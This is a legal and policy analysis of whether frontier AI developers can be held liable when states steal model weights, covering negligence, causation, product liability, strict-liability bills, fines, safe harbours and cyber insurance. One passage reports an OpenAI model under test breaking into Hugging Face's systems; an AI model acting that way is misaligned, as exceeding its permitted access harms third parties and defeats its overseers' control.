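A stolen model may do its harm months later and on another continent, so a developer would rely heavily on this case. The case's point about prompt reporting would also help a developer that found a theft quickly and told the authorities. But time and distance matter mostly because they make harm harder to foresee, and a government that goes to great trouble to steal a model can be expected to use it. Developers have also had many warnings, unlike the defendant in the Maryland case. The family's claim would be weaker than those in the California cases in one respect. Those cases involved a simple precaution, taking the key out of the ignition, and no developer has a similarly simple way to stop a foreign intelligence service.

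### What is reasonable care against a state?

Negligence law doesn't require a developer to defeat every attacker. Under the usual test, which Judge Learned Hand stated as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Shavell makes the same comparison in his model. By this test, the developer that rejected the $2 billion programme described earlier was clearly careless, because the programme would have prevented $15 billion of expected harm to outsiders. A real jury wouldn't have such figures and would instead hear experts disagree about how likely a theft was, how harmful it would be, and how much tighter controls would slow research.

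Juries therefore look at what similar companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug owners supplied them then. He reasoned that industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable.

Both halves of that principle matter for frontier developers. If most of them are at about SL3, a developer at that level can say that it did what its competitors did. The family can answer that the whole industry has lagged, and point out that RAND set out the measures for SL4 and SL5 in 2024. The strength of that answer would depend on how feasible the missing measures were. An expert could probably persuade a jury that the developer should have isolated its storage and limited how fast data could leave.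 It would be much harder to show that the developer should already have reached SL5, when even the drafters of a standard for that level hope for SL5 only by 2028 or 2029. RAND's levels have no legal force, and a judge would treat them as one expert opinion among others.

A developer's own published commitments could help the family more. Courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what it considered reasonable, without treating them as the legal standard. A developer that promised certain controls and didn't have them would be in a weak position. It is harder to predict how a jury would treat a developer that said openly, as Anthropic did in 2025, that it did not expect to stop state programmes targeting it specifically. The statement proves that the company knew about the danger, but it also shows that the company made a considered decision and told the public. If juries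 mainly took such statements as admissions, developers would have reason to publish vaguer policies.

The family's best chance is to identify a specific, avoidable security lapse. Even capable intelligence services often use an easy way in when one exists, such as a contractor's forgotten account or a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. A jury can fault the developer for such a lapse without deciding whether anyone could have withstood the attacker's best effort. If the attackers instead combined several unknown software flaws in an attack built for this one target, the developer would probably win.

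Legislation could settle much of this argument. In the Indiana case, the judges refused to treat theft as an automatic excuse because legislators had passed detailed rules on storing explosives, partly to prevent deliberate explosions. Courts often treat breaking such a rule as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, but Congress has passed no comparable rules for model weights.

### Proving that the lapse made a difference

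Most claims would probably fail on causation. The family has to show that better security would have prevented the theft, that the attackers used the stolen model against the hospital, and that the attack would otherwise have failed or done less damage. Courts usually require proof that each of these is more likely than not.

Considering only the theft, suppose a careless developer faced a 20% risk and the precaution it omitted would have reduced that to 5%. The precaution would have stopped fifteen of every twenty thefts from such a developer, so there is a 75% chance that it would have stopped this one. If it would have reduced the risk only to 12%, the chance is 40%, and the family loses under the ordinary rule, even though the precaution would have spared outsiders $8 billion of expected harm in the earlier example. An omitted precaution has to cut the risk by more than half to pass the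 test. Few single measures can do that against a state willing to try several of the 38 routes on RAND's list.

Courts sometimes relax the ordinary rule that a plaintiff must prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which Ramakrishnan discusses, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In a case where a captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who fell overboard, the court ordered full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. Some judges have gone further and required a very careless defendant to disprove causation. Juries usually decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so strong proof of one tends to make up for weak proof of the other.

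These doctrines would help the family most in showing that the developer's lapse caused the theft. A storage lapse is careless because it makes theft more likely, so Calabresi's reasoning applies directly, even when the precaution would have reduced the risk only to 12%. The doctrines would help much less in showing which model the attackers used. The chemist in the Indiana case could compare residue from the bombed house with the company's stock, but investigators usually can't tell from malicious code which model, if any, helped to write it.

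Courts have sometimes let victims recover without identifying whose product hurt them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman harmed by a drug that her mother had taken in pregnancy to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. That approach depended on many companies having sold the same dangerous drug, so it fits poorly when one developer's weights have been stolen and the harm may instead have come from tools that someone else supplied lawfully, or from the attackers' own skill.

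The anthrax litigation shows how long a dispute about causation can last. In July 2011, nearly three years after the Florida ruling, the United States was still asking the trial court to rule in its favour, partly by arguing that its conduct was not the factual cause of the death. By then the FBI had concluded that a scientist at the army laboratory had sent the letters. The government settled with the family for $2.5 million later that year, before trial.

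Ramakrishnan considers a case like the hospital's, in which the evidence only suggests that a developer's model may have enabled an attack on critical infrastructure. He expects that a judge would often have little basis for sending such a case to a jury without one of the relaxed rules, most of which require proof that the developer was careless. He adds that switching to strict liability might not avoid the problem, because judges could then apply the causation requirement more severely.

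### Losses that the law doesn't compensate

The patient's family is at least better placed than people who lose only money, because the general duty of care that Ramakrishnan relies on concerns physical harm. If the attack had instead closed a port, a factory that lost a month's sales because its parts did not arrive would have suffered pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. American courts generally don't let strangers recover such losses in negligence, because one careless act could otherwise lead to an almost unlimited number of claims.

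Courts have made exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed employees to sue their employer after thieves took their personal data and used it to file false tax returns. But the employer had required those employees to hand over their data, whereas people harmed with a stolen model usually have no connection with its developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, but only when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

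This excludes much of what a state might do with stolen weights. A cyberattack can cost thousands of businesses money without injuring anyone, and negligence law does not compensate for the general loss of national security described earlier. A developer would therefore face claims for only a fraction of the external harm, even if it had obviously been careless.

Even a successful claimant may not collect the full damages. Some states divide damages according to each wrongdoer's share of the blame. If a jury assigned most of the blame to the hackers, the family could have to recover that share from a foreign government. Other states make a careless defendant pay the full amount if it failed to guard against the crime that occurred.

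### Why product liability doesn't fill the gap

Victims of a defective product can often recover from its maker without proving carelessness in the ordinary way, so the family would not have to argue about whether the developer's security was reasonable. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot does.

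Winning that argument would not help the hospital patient's family because, as Ramakrishnan explains, product liability covers only harm from a product that the defendant sold or otherwise distributed. A developer that stores a model carelessly, or loses it on the way to a government laboratory, has done neither. Some courts have extended the rules to leases and similar transactions, but only to commercial suppliers in the chain of distribution. He thinks stretching them to cover storage would be an aggressive change with awkward side effects, because product liability applies to everyone in that chain. A hobbyist who built a free application on an openly published model could then be liable for its flaws.

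Many stolen models would already be on sale as an online service, so the family might argue that the developer had distributed the model. The developer could answer that it had never supplied the copy that did the harm. The complaint would also be about the developer's servers and staff, whereas product liability concerns a product's design, manufacture or warnings. A thief who had removed the model's trained refusals would also have altered the product.

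### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) tightens the rules on defective products and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. It treats the AI provider as the manufacturer, which is liable even if it was not at fault. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

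The EU's new product liability directive probably doesn't reach stolen weights. It covers products that a company has commercially placed on the market or put into service, and a model stolen before release has been neither. The closest precedent is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Veedfald* (2001), which concerned a defective fluid that a Danish hospital used to prepare a kidney for transplant. Under the previous directive, from 1985, manufacturers could escape liability by proving that they had not put the product into circulation. The court didn't allow the hospital that defence, but said it was meant mainly for cases in which someone other than the producer had caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. Theft is an obvious example. In 2006 the court added that a product is in circulation once it leaves production and enters a marketing process in the form in which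 the producer offers it to the public.

The answer is less certain for a model that Europeans already use as a service. A victim could argue that the developer placed the model on the market and that poor protection made it defective. Under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect. That should help a customer whose own AI system is unsafe because a hacker can exploit a flaw in it. Someone hurt by a stolen copy has a weaker argument, because that copy never went through the developer's marketing process. The judges in *Veedfald* also said that the rules don't cover uses contrary to the producer's intention.

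Even if a court accepted the claim, the directive would not cover most losses from a large cyberattack. Only individuals can claim under it, so the hospital would get nothing. It also excludes pure economic loss, damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction of data used for professional purposes. National fault rules still apply, so a European patient's family could sue the developer for carelessness, but they would again have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm.

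## How could liability law be changed to reach thefts by states?

Under current law, the hospital patient's family has to prove that the developer was careless, that its carelessness let the thieves in, and that the attackers used the stolen model. Legislators could remove the need to prove carelessness, raise the damages, or fine the developer for the theft itself. They could also offer immunity to developers that meet a security standard.

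Most proposals to change liability law concern AI systems that misbehave or that customers misuse. One exception is *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a statement to the US Senate by Mackenzie Arnold, then head of strategy at a legal research institute. Arnold asked Congress to consider either strict liability for harm done with stolen weights or a legal duty to keep weights secure.

### Strict liability for a dangerous activity

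American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should treat advanced AI the same way. He wrote after an OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. He argues that developers should pay for such events if they cannot fully prevent them, and that strict liability would spare judges from studying cutting-edge research to decide what care was reasonable. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for risks of injury and property damage. His version would also make the company hosting the model and the person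 using it liable, but for a stolen copy both would probably be the thief.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who has done the most to develop the case for strict liability, makes an argument that applies better to theft by states. He notes that courts ask narrow questions in ordinary negligence cases. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they used well-established safety practices. Those practices do not keep out the most capable states. A developer that follows them can avoid liability for negligence without doing more, but strict liability would still give it a reason to invent better defences, keep fewer copies of the weights, or put off training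 a model it cannot protect.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence. Courts have found drug companies careless for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, so a jury can fault the decision to do something at all. By the same reasoning, a jury could find it careless to train a model that nobody can protect from theft. That would be a bold finding, though, if every competitor was training similar models.

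Strict liability after a theft has some precedent. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken. The Alaska Supreme Court held the company storing the explosives strictly liable despite the thieves' crime. But a stolen model, unlike those explosives, would do its damage away from where it was stored.

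New legislation could make it unnecessary to argue from such cases. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures drafted by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure criterion might help the factory that loses sales when a cyberattack closes a port.

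The bill does not mention theft. It classifies developing, training and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous, but not storing them. Another clause, however, covers all catastrophic harm "caused by a frontier AI model", which seems broad enough to include a stolen one. The bill would still let the developer argue that its own part in the harm was too remote. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, clearly wouldn't cover theft. It makes the developer liable when an AI system commits a wrong that neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could have foreseen, whereas a thief intends the harm.

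#### What strict liability would add

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to trace the harm to a stolen model. In the earlier illustration, the chance q that a theft ends in payment was 5%, partly because only half of the traced claims succeeded. If strict liability made all of them succeed, q would rise to 10%. A developer that could pay the whole $100 billion would then buy the $2 billion security programme, since it breaks even when q is 8.3%. A developer that could pay only $50 billion would still not buy it, because it breaks even only when q is 16.7%.

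Ramakrishnan mainly objects that AI companies don't capture all the benefits of their work, so making them bear all the costs would discourage things that are good for society. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to hack into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A strictly liable developer might respond by making its model a worse teacher. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting companies impose risks on others as a hidden subsidy. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still gain by switching off the feature that could lead to a lawsuit.

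This objection is weaker when the rule covers only stolen copies, because the developer would have little reason to make the service worse for its customers, who would be using a different copy. But the rule would still discourage training. Even with the $2 billion programme, the developer in the illustration has a 5% risk of theft, which would cost it $5 billion on average if every theft led to full payment. It would not build a model that earned it $4 billion, even if the model were worth far more to the public.

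Ramakrishnan's other objection is the insolvency problem described earlier. The Future of Life Institute's bill has this problem because it applies only to very large harms. The bill would probably work best for thefts that did a few billion dollars of damage, which a large developer could pay for.

Judges are unlikely to make this change themselves. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan points out that common activities don't normally qualify as abnormally dangerous, and he expects models with dangerous capabilities to become common.

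Arnold points out that if developers are liable for harm done with stolen weights but not with published ones, they can escape liability by publishing their weights. The Future of Life Institute's bill deals with this by making developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of releasing a model's weights.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

A court cannot collect full damages from a defendant bankrupted by the disaster it caused. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts collect earlier, when an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done much more. Courts would award ordinary compensation plus punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe the developer risked.

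In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and the drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury finds that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. This extra award is for harm that has not happened, whereas the multiplier that Polinsky and Shavell recommend makes up for injuries that nobody pays for.

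Weil acknowledges that courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that they distrust awards many times larger than the compensation. The award in his example is 200 times larger. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he expects that legislation is the more likely route. Legislators can also announce the rule in advance, which matters because developers will change their behaviour only if they expect to pay.

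A jury would also have to quantify the risk of a disaster that never occurred. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after a failure, when more is known. This is fair, but a regulator who overestimates the risk can revise a rule the next year, while a developer cannot easily recover from a mistaken $2 billion verdict.

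For theft, his proposal needs a case with modest, provable harm, which a theft by criminals could provide. If a gang stole a model and used it to extort money from hospitals, the hospitals could sue the developer, and a jury might conclude that the same security lapse would have let in someone much more dangerous.

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and uses them quietly, nobody has an injury to sue over, and courts generally award punitive damages only to someone who has proved an underlying claim. Federal courts would probably not hear a suit based on the danger alone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue for damages in federal court solely over a risk of future harm that never materialises.

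Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if such warning cases are rare, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small harms do little to prevent catastrophes. He thinks neither is likely for AI in general, but both seem likely for theft. A developer could remove most of its exposure to liability by keeping out criminals, which takes roughly SL3, and would gain almost nothing under his scheme from the much more expensive defences against states. He also accepts that developers may be unable to resist state hackers, and that some security rules, together with direct government help, may be warranted.

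### A penalty for the theft itself

A legislature could fine a developer whenever someone steals its weights, even if no one can prove harm. California's consumer privacy law has a similar rule for personal data. If thieves take people's unencrypted data because a business lacked reasonable security, each person can claim an amount set by law, originally $100 to $750, without showing that they lost money. A theft of model weights doesn't identify people to compensate, so the state would have to collect the fine.

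Removing the need to prove causation greatly reduces the penalty needed to make security worth buying. Suppose again that half of all thefts come to light. The developer in the illustration would buy the $2 billion programme if it expected a fine of about $16.7 billion for each discovered theft. Under a compensation rule with q at 5%, it would have to expect an award of $167 billion. A rich developer could pay the fine, which also covers losses that no private person can claim, such as the advantage a rival military gains.

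A developer can be fined only if somebody discovers the theft, so the fine must be larger when discovery is less likely. If only one theft in ten were discovered, the fine would have to be $83 billion, and a developer with $50 billion would ignore the part it couldn't pay. No fine would deter that developer enough unless at least a sixth of all thefts were discovered.

An employee of the developer is the most likely person to discover a theft, and the employee's report would trigger the fine. The fine would therefore strengthen the incentive that liability already gives developers not to look for thefts. Legislators could reduce the fine for a developer that reports a theft promptly, an approach that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed in 1994. If outsiders would find half of the thefts that a developer kept quiet about, silence would cost it an average of $8.3 billion, and a fine slightly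 below that would persuade it to report. If outsiders would find only one in twenty, the reduced fine would have to be under $0.9 billion, which is too small to justify the programme. A reduced fine would also not affect thefts that the developer never notices.

Fining a company that foreign spies have robbed may also seem unjust, especially if no company could have stopped them. Defenders can say that the fine is a price for holding something dangerous, just as a strictly liable blasting company pays for damage even when it did nothing wrong. Even so, a government would struggle to defend the policy in public if it fined a developer it had failed to warn about a known operation.

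#### When a penalty becomes a mandate

The law could meet this complaint by fining only developers with poor security. An official would then have to decide what counts as adequate security, as a jury does in a negligence case, and developers would soon ask for the standard in writing. If the fine applied to poor security even when no theft had occurred, the authority would also need inspectors, and the result would be a security mandate. That version would have an important advantage against theft by states, because inspectors can find poor security without identifying the thief.

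California came close to this in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered developers of the largest models. It would have required them to protect models against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded intruders who are often states. The attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that cost $200 million to train, that is at most $20 million, around a thousandth of the fine needed in the illustration. A LawAI commentary supported the bill's penalties but recommended strict liability as well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

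Arnold's minimum request also amounts to a mandate. Congress would require leading developers to maintain adequate security, and a qualified agency would update the requirements as threats changed.

### Immunity for developers that meet a standard

Safe harbours instead reward good security with legal protection. Several American states already offer them for data breaches. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a breach allegedly caused by poor security can defend itself by showing that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. A Connecticut law from the same year protects compliant businesses only from punitive damages, and in 2025 Texas gave similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

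There is little public evidence on whether these laws have prevented breaches, and it would be hard to get, because companies also adopt the frameworks to satisfy customers and insurers, and many breach lawsuits settle or fail before a court considers the defence. The frameworks describe good practice for ordinary organisations, so a business that follows them may still fail to stop a capable intelligence service.

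The best argument for a safe harbour is that a developer would be judged by a standard it can read in advance, rather than by a jury's later judgment. If the standard includes detailed access records and monitoring, the developer can also be confident that looking for intruders will count in its favour. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, adds that immunity should in principle make companies more open about their practices. Arnold would pair strict liability with the option to apply for a safe harbour, partly because even scrupulous security sometimes fails.

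Immunity is valuable only to a company that expects to be sued successfully. In the illustration, a developer with $50 billion, a 20% risk of theft and a q of 5% expects to pay victims $0.5 billion. If the $2 billion programme earned it complete immunity, the developer would save that sum and $0.75 billion of its own losses. It would still be $0.75 billion worse off, so it would rather risk being sued.

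Choosing the level of the standard is just as difficult. A safe harbour at SL3 would remove the threat of lawsuits once developers could stop criminals, and developers could not meet one at SL5 for several years.

#### Bills that offer immunity

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, would require little of developers in exchange for protection from liability. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety and security protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model. Critical harms include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the model helped someone make.

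The protocol must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, but the bill sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that described weak security and followed its own description could be immune after a terrorist group used its stolen model to make a pathogen. The immunity would not cover our hospital case, because it extends to other crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human intervention. It is also unclear how the conditions for immunity would apply to a model stolen before release, since they concern what the developer had published and done by the time of release.

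The bill does not appear to have become law. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, which adds reporting requirements for large developers, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

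Congress has considered bills to limit AI developers' liability and bills to expand it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish information about their models. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. Neither bill is aimed at theft, and neither had become law by August 2026, when Axios described a statute on intimate images as the main federal law specific to AI.

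### The sceptics

Some critics think any expansion of AI liability would do more harm than good. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American innovation has flourished where liability was limited, as with COVID vaccines, rocket launches and above all software, whose makers usually disclaim responsibility in their contracts. He says exposing software to the full tort system could bring that innovation "to a dramatic halt". Ramakrishnan shares part of this worry and cites evidence that lawsuits have driven useful vaccines off the market.

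Ball sees a problem with leaving the law as it is, because judges could impose broad liability without a legislature voting for it. He considers two compromises. In one, developers would accept a public or private regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. In the other, an industry or standards body would define best practice, and following it would protect developers. A company with a better idea could ignore the standard and rely on its insurance.

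Ball leans more toward contracts, which AI systems might negotiate between developers and business customers, with developers receiving protection from lawsuits in return. These contracts could compensate some bystanders, but a thief would not have signed one, so people harmed with a stolen model would get nothing unless the developer had promised to pay them. Ball says his contract system probably would not cover catastrophic risks by itself.

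He also doubts that liability would work well for those risks. He reads the evidence as showing that it gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent rare disasters, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. He suggests addressing catastrophes with technical standards written specifically for them, or with a collective insurance scheme that has federal support, like the one for nuclear power.

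## Have cyber insurers made their customers more secure?

Ball suggests some developers could rely on insurance, which would make a theft less likely only if the insurer pushed the developer to prevent losses as well as paying for them. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is a way to test whether insurers do this. In 2001 the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that every business would buy it and that those with safer products would pay less (Mauro and Grossman, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance*, 2025). By 2025 customers worldwide were paying about $16 billion a year for it (Pain and Romanosky, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, 2026).

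Both works have ties to the insurance industry. The insurer Coalition funded Mauro and Grossman's research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies, published the other, although one of its writers, Romanosky, works at RAND. Both pairs of writers favour a larger role for insurers, so their criticism that insurers have so far done much less for security than they could is more credible.

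### From the application form to the claim

A company that applies for cyber insurance usually fills in a questionnaire. The insurer may ask whether staff need more than a password to log in, how quickly the company installs software fixes, and whether it keeps backups. Some insurers also scan the company's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses or require a penetration test.

Insurers need this information because a company knows more about its own defences than they do. If an insurer charged everyone the same price, its policy would be better value for careless companies than for careful ones, so it would attract the customers most likely to claim. Economists call this adverse selection.

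After the assessment, the insurer can refuse cover or set conditions. Allianz turned down an airport that did not require multifactor login for remote access and managed its backups badly. Chubb introduced a clause that gives customers 45 days to fix a known software flaw, after which they bear a growing share of any loss it causes. Insurers can also vary the price. At-Bay offers 15% off to customers that use certain Microsoft security features.

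A company with cyber insurance may take less care because its insurer will pay for much of the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers limit it by capping payouts and leaving the customer to bear the first part of each loss. Many also give advice during the policy. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it.

An insurer's last resort is to refuse to pay a customer that lied on its application. In 2022 an insurer sued a manufacturer, alleging that it had overstated its use of multifactor login, which protected only its firewall. The case ended with the cancellation of the policy. Another insurer had earlier sued Cottage Health, a hospital network, alleging that it had failed to maintain the safeguards described in its application. A court dismissed that suit because the insurer had not first tried to settle the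 dispute out of court.

Customers probably don't expect insurers to reject their claims because of poor security. The security company Sophos surveyed 5,600 IT professionals in 2022 and found that insurers had paid at least part of the costs in 98% of cases where the victim had cover for ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. American regulators' figures for 2024 show 28,555 claims closed without payment and 9,941 closed with payment. But the unpaid claims probably include many incidents that cost less than the customer's deductible, and the figures don't show how many claims insurers rejected because of poor security.

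### Do companies improve their security to get cover?

Many companies say that applying for insurance led them to strengthen their security. Pain and Romanosky cite a 2024 Sophos survey in which 76% of companies had invested more in their defences in order to apply. In another survey, by Delinea, 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell security products, so they benefit if people believe that insurers require such products.

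A 2025 study of hospitals suggests the same. Aden Klein surveyed 116 American hospitals in ten health systems for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. Premier's *Economics of Cyber Policies for Critical Care* reports that most respondents had raised their security budgets, hired or promoted security staff, or adopted recommended controls to qualify for insurance. Klein works for Premier, and the hospitals are its members. If each system buys insurance for all its hospitals, the survey covers only ten buyers.

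These answers deserve some weight, because the respondents presumably know what their insurer asked for. They know less about what they would have done without those requirements. Hospitals had other reasons to spend more on security, since ransomware gangs were attacking them throughout this period.

The best-known figures on which controls work come from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which compares customers' descriptions of their own security with their later claims. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Each 25% increase in the share of computers running software that detects intruders was associated with a 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant multifactor login was associated with a 9% lower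 likelihood of a breach than weaker kinds.

These correlations may not be causal, as the result for rehearsals illustrates. A rehearsal teaches staff what to do after an intruder gets in, so it is unlikely to keep intruders out directly. It may stop a small incident from becoming a serious one. It may also be a sign of a well-run company that does many other things properly. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning encourages better security habits in general.

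Even if the controls all prevent breaches, the study doesn't show that companies have them because of insurers. Regulators, customers and boards ask for the same controls. To measure the insurers' effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and did not face an insurer's demands, before and after those demands began.

The rise of ransomware offers the closest thing to a test of whether insurers make their customers more secure. Between 2015 and 2020, American cyber insurers' claims rose from about 41 cents to 67 cents for each dollar of premium. Insurers responded with higher prices and narrower cover, and interviewees told RUSI researchers that insurers' questionnaires had become much longer and more technical since early 2021. Insurers do become more demanding when they lose money. But uninsured companies faced the same gangs and read the same news, so the timing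 alone can't show how much of any improvement came from insurers.

### What insurers check and what they charge for

Studies of insurers' own practices found less influence on security than the customer surveys suggest. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) drew on interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and on several earlier studies. Application forms asked about security, but often superficially, and brokers for larger clients sometimes replaced the form with a meeting or phone call. Some questions went unanswered, and one underwriter said a customer could get cover without naming the outside suppliers it depended on.

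Underwriters told Woods and Moore that they gave discounts to customers who made a good overall impression but could not say what a particular control was worth. An earlier study of pricing formulas filed with American regulators found that many did not include security. Woods and Moore put the share at 45%, whereas Mauro and Grossman's account of the same study implies 65%. Mauro and Grossman also describe a small business whose chief executive testified to the US Senate in 2015. The firm had fully adopted the National Institute of Standards and Technology's security framework, but the insurer's renewal form had no place to report this. The premium rose 12% because the firm's revenue had grown.

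Insurers have better tools now, but more recent data suggest that they don't make full use of them. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied policies sold between 2019 and 2022 through one of the largest American brokers, and summarises the results in Pain and Romanosky's report. Riskier companies were more likely to buy cover, as adverse selection would predict. Whether insurers accepted a company depended on its answers about its own security. Scores that outside firms calculated from scans had no significant effect on acceptance and barely affected premiums, even though such scores help to predict breaches. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping payouts, especially for large companies.

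Ning found no evidence that companies became riskier after buying insurance, which eases concern about moral hazard. But insurance that leaves security unchanged doesn't solve the problem that liability is meant to solve. The data come from one broker, and Ning notes that some insurers may not have had access to the outside scores.

A discount would have to be very large to change a frontier developer's decision. Suppose an insurer charges a premium equal to its expected loss and always pays after a theft. The $2 billion programme in the earlier illustration cuts the risk of theft by 15 percentage points, so the fall in premium alone would pay for the programme only if the insurer covered more than $13 billion of the developer's losses. In the Berkeley survey, 80% of respondents had cover of less than $40 million.

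Woods and Moore give a more basic reason to expect little from discounts. An insurer covers only part of what a breach costs its customer, so the customer usually gains more from a security measure than the insurer does. A sensible company would already have bought any measure worth its price, and an insurer has no reason to pay for the rest. The exception is a measure that also protects the insurer's other customers, but none of the nine underwriters mentioned this. A frontier developer's insurer would therefore care about harm to outsiders only to the extent that its policy covered their claims.

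Talesh, who studied the industry through interviews, observation and documents, calls insurers' risk management services largely symbolic because they reassure customers and the public without improving data security. This seems too harsh for a small firm that had no multifactor login until an insurer demanded it, but more plausible for large companies with their own security teams.

### What happens when premiums fall

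Insurers can impose strict security requirements only if customers can't get a better deal elsewhere. Between the mid-2000s and the late 2010s, many insurers were competing for customers and claims were low, so insurers largely gave up the detailed inspections they had carried out earlier. Woods and Moore describe brokers who steered clients to the insurers with the easiest application process, which led to a "race to the bottom". Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broad cover with few obligations than by finding a cheaper policy with strict ones.

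The market has turned in customers' favour again. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators, says in its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* that premiums rose by 61% in 2021 and 48% in 2022. They rose by less than 2% in 2023 and fell by 7% in 2024, to $9.14 billion. The number of policies held by customers of US-based insurers hardly changed in 2024, while reported claims rose by almost 40%. Prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

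Prices may have fallen partly because customers have become safer, and the NAIC says that underwriters have looked favourably on companies' investment in security. Since claims have risen, however, better security is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The figures don't show whether insurers have relaxed their security requirements as well as cutting prices, but an insurer that insists on an expensive control risks losing the customer to one that doesn't.

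The payment card industry avoided this problem because the card companies wrote one security standard together and can stop a shop from taking cards. But after nearly every well-known theft of card data, investigators found that the victim had broken the rules, which has made other companies less willing to spend money on following them. Woods and Moore think insurers would probably break competition law if they agreed on a joint standard.

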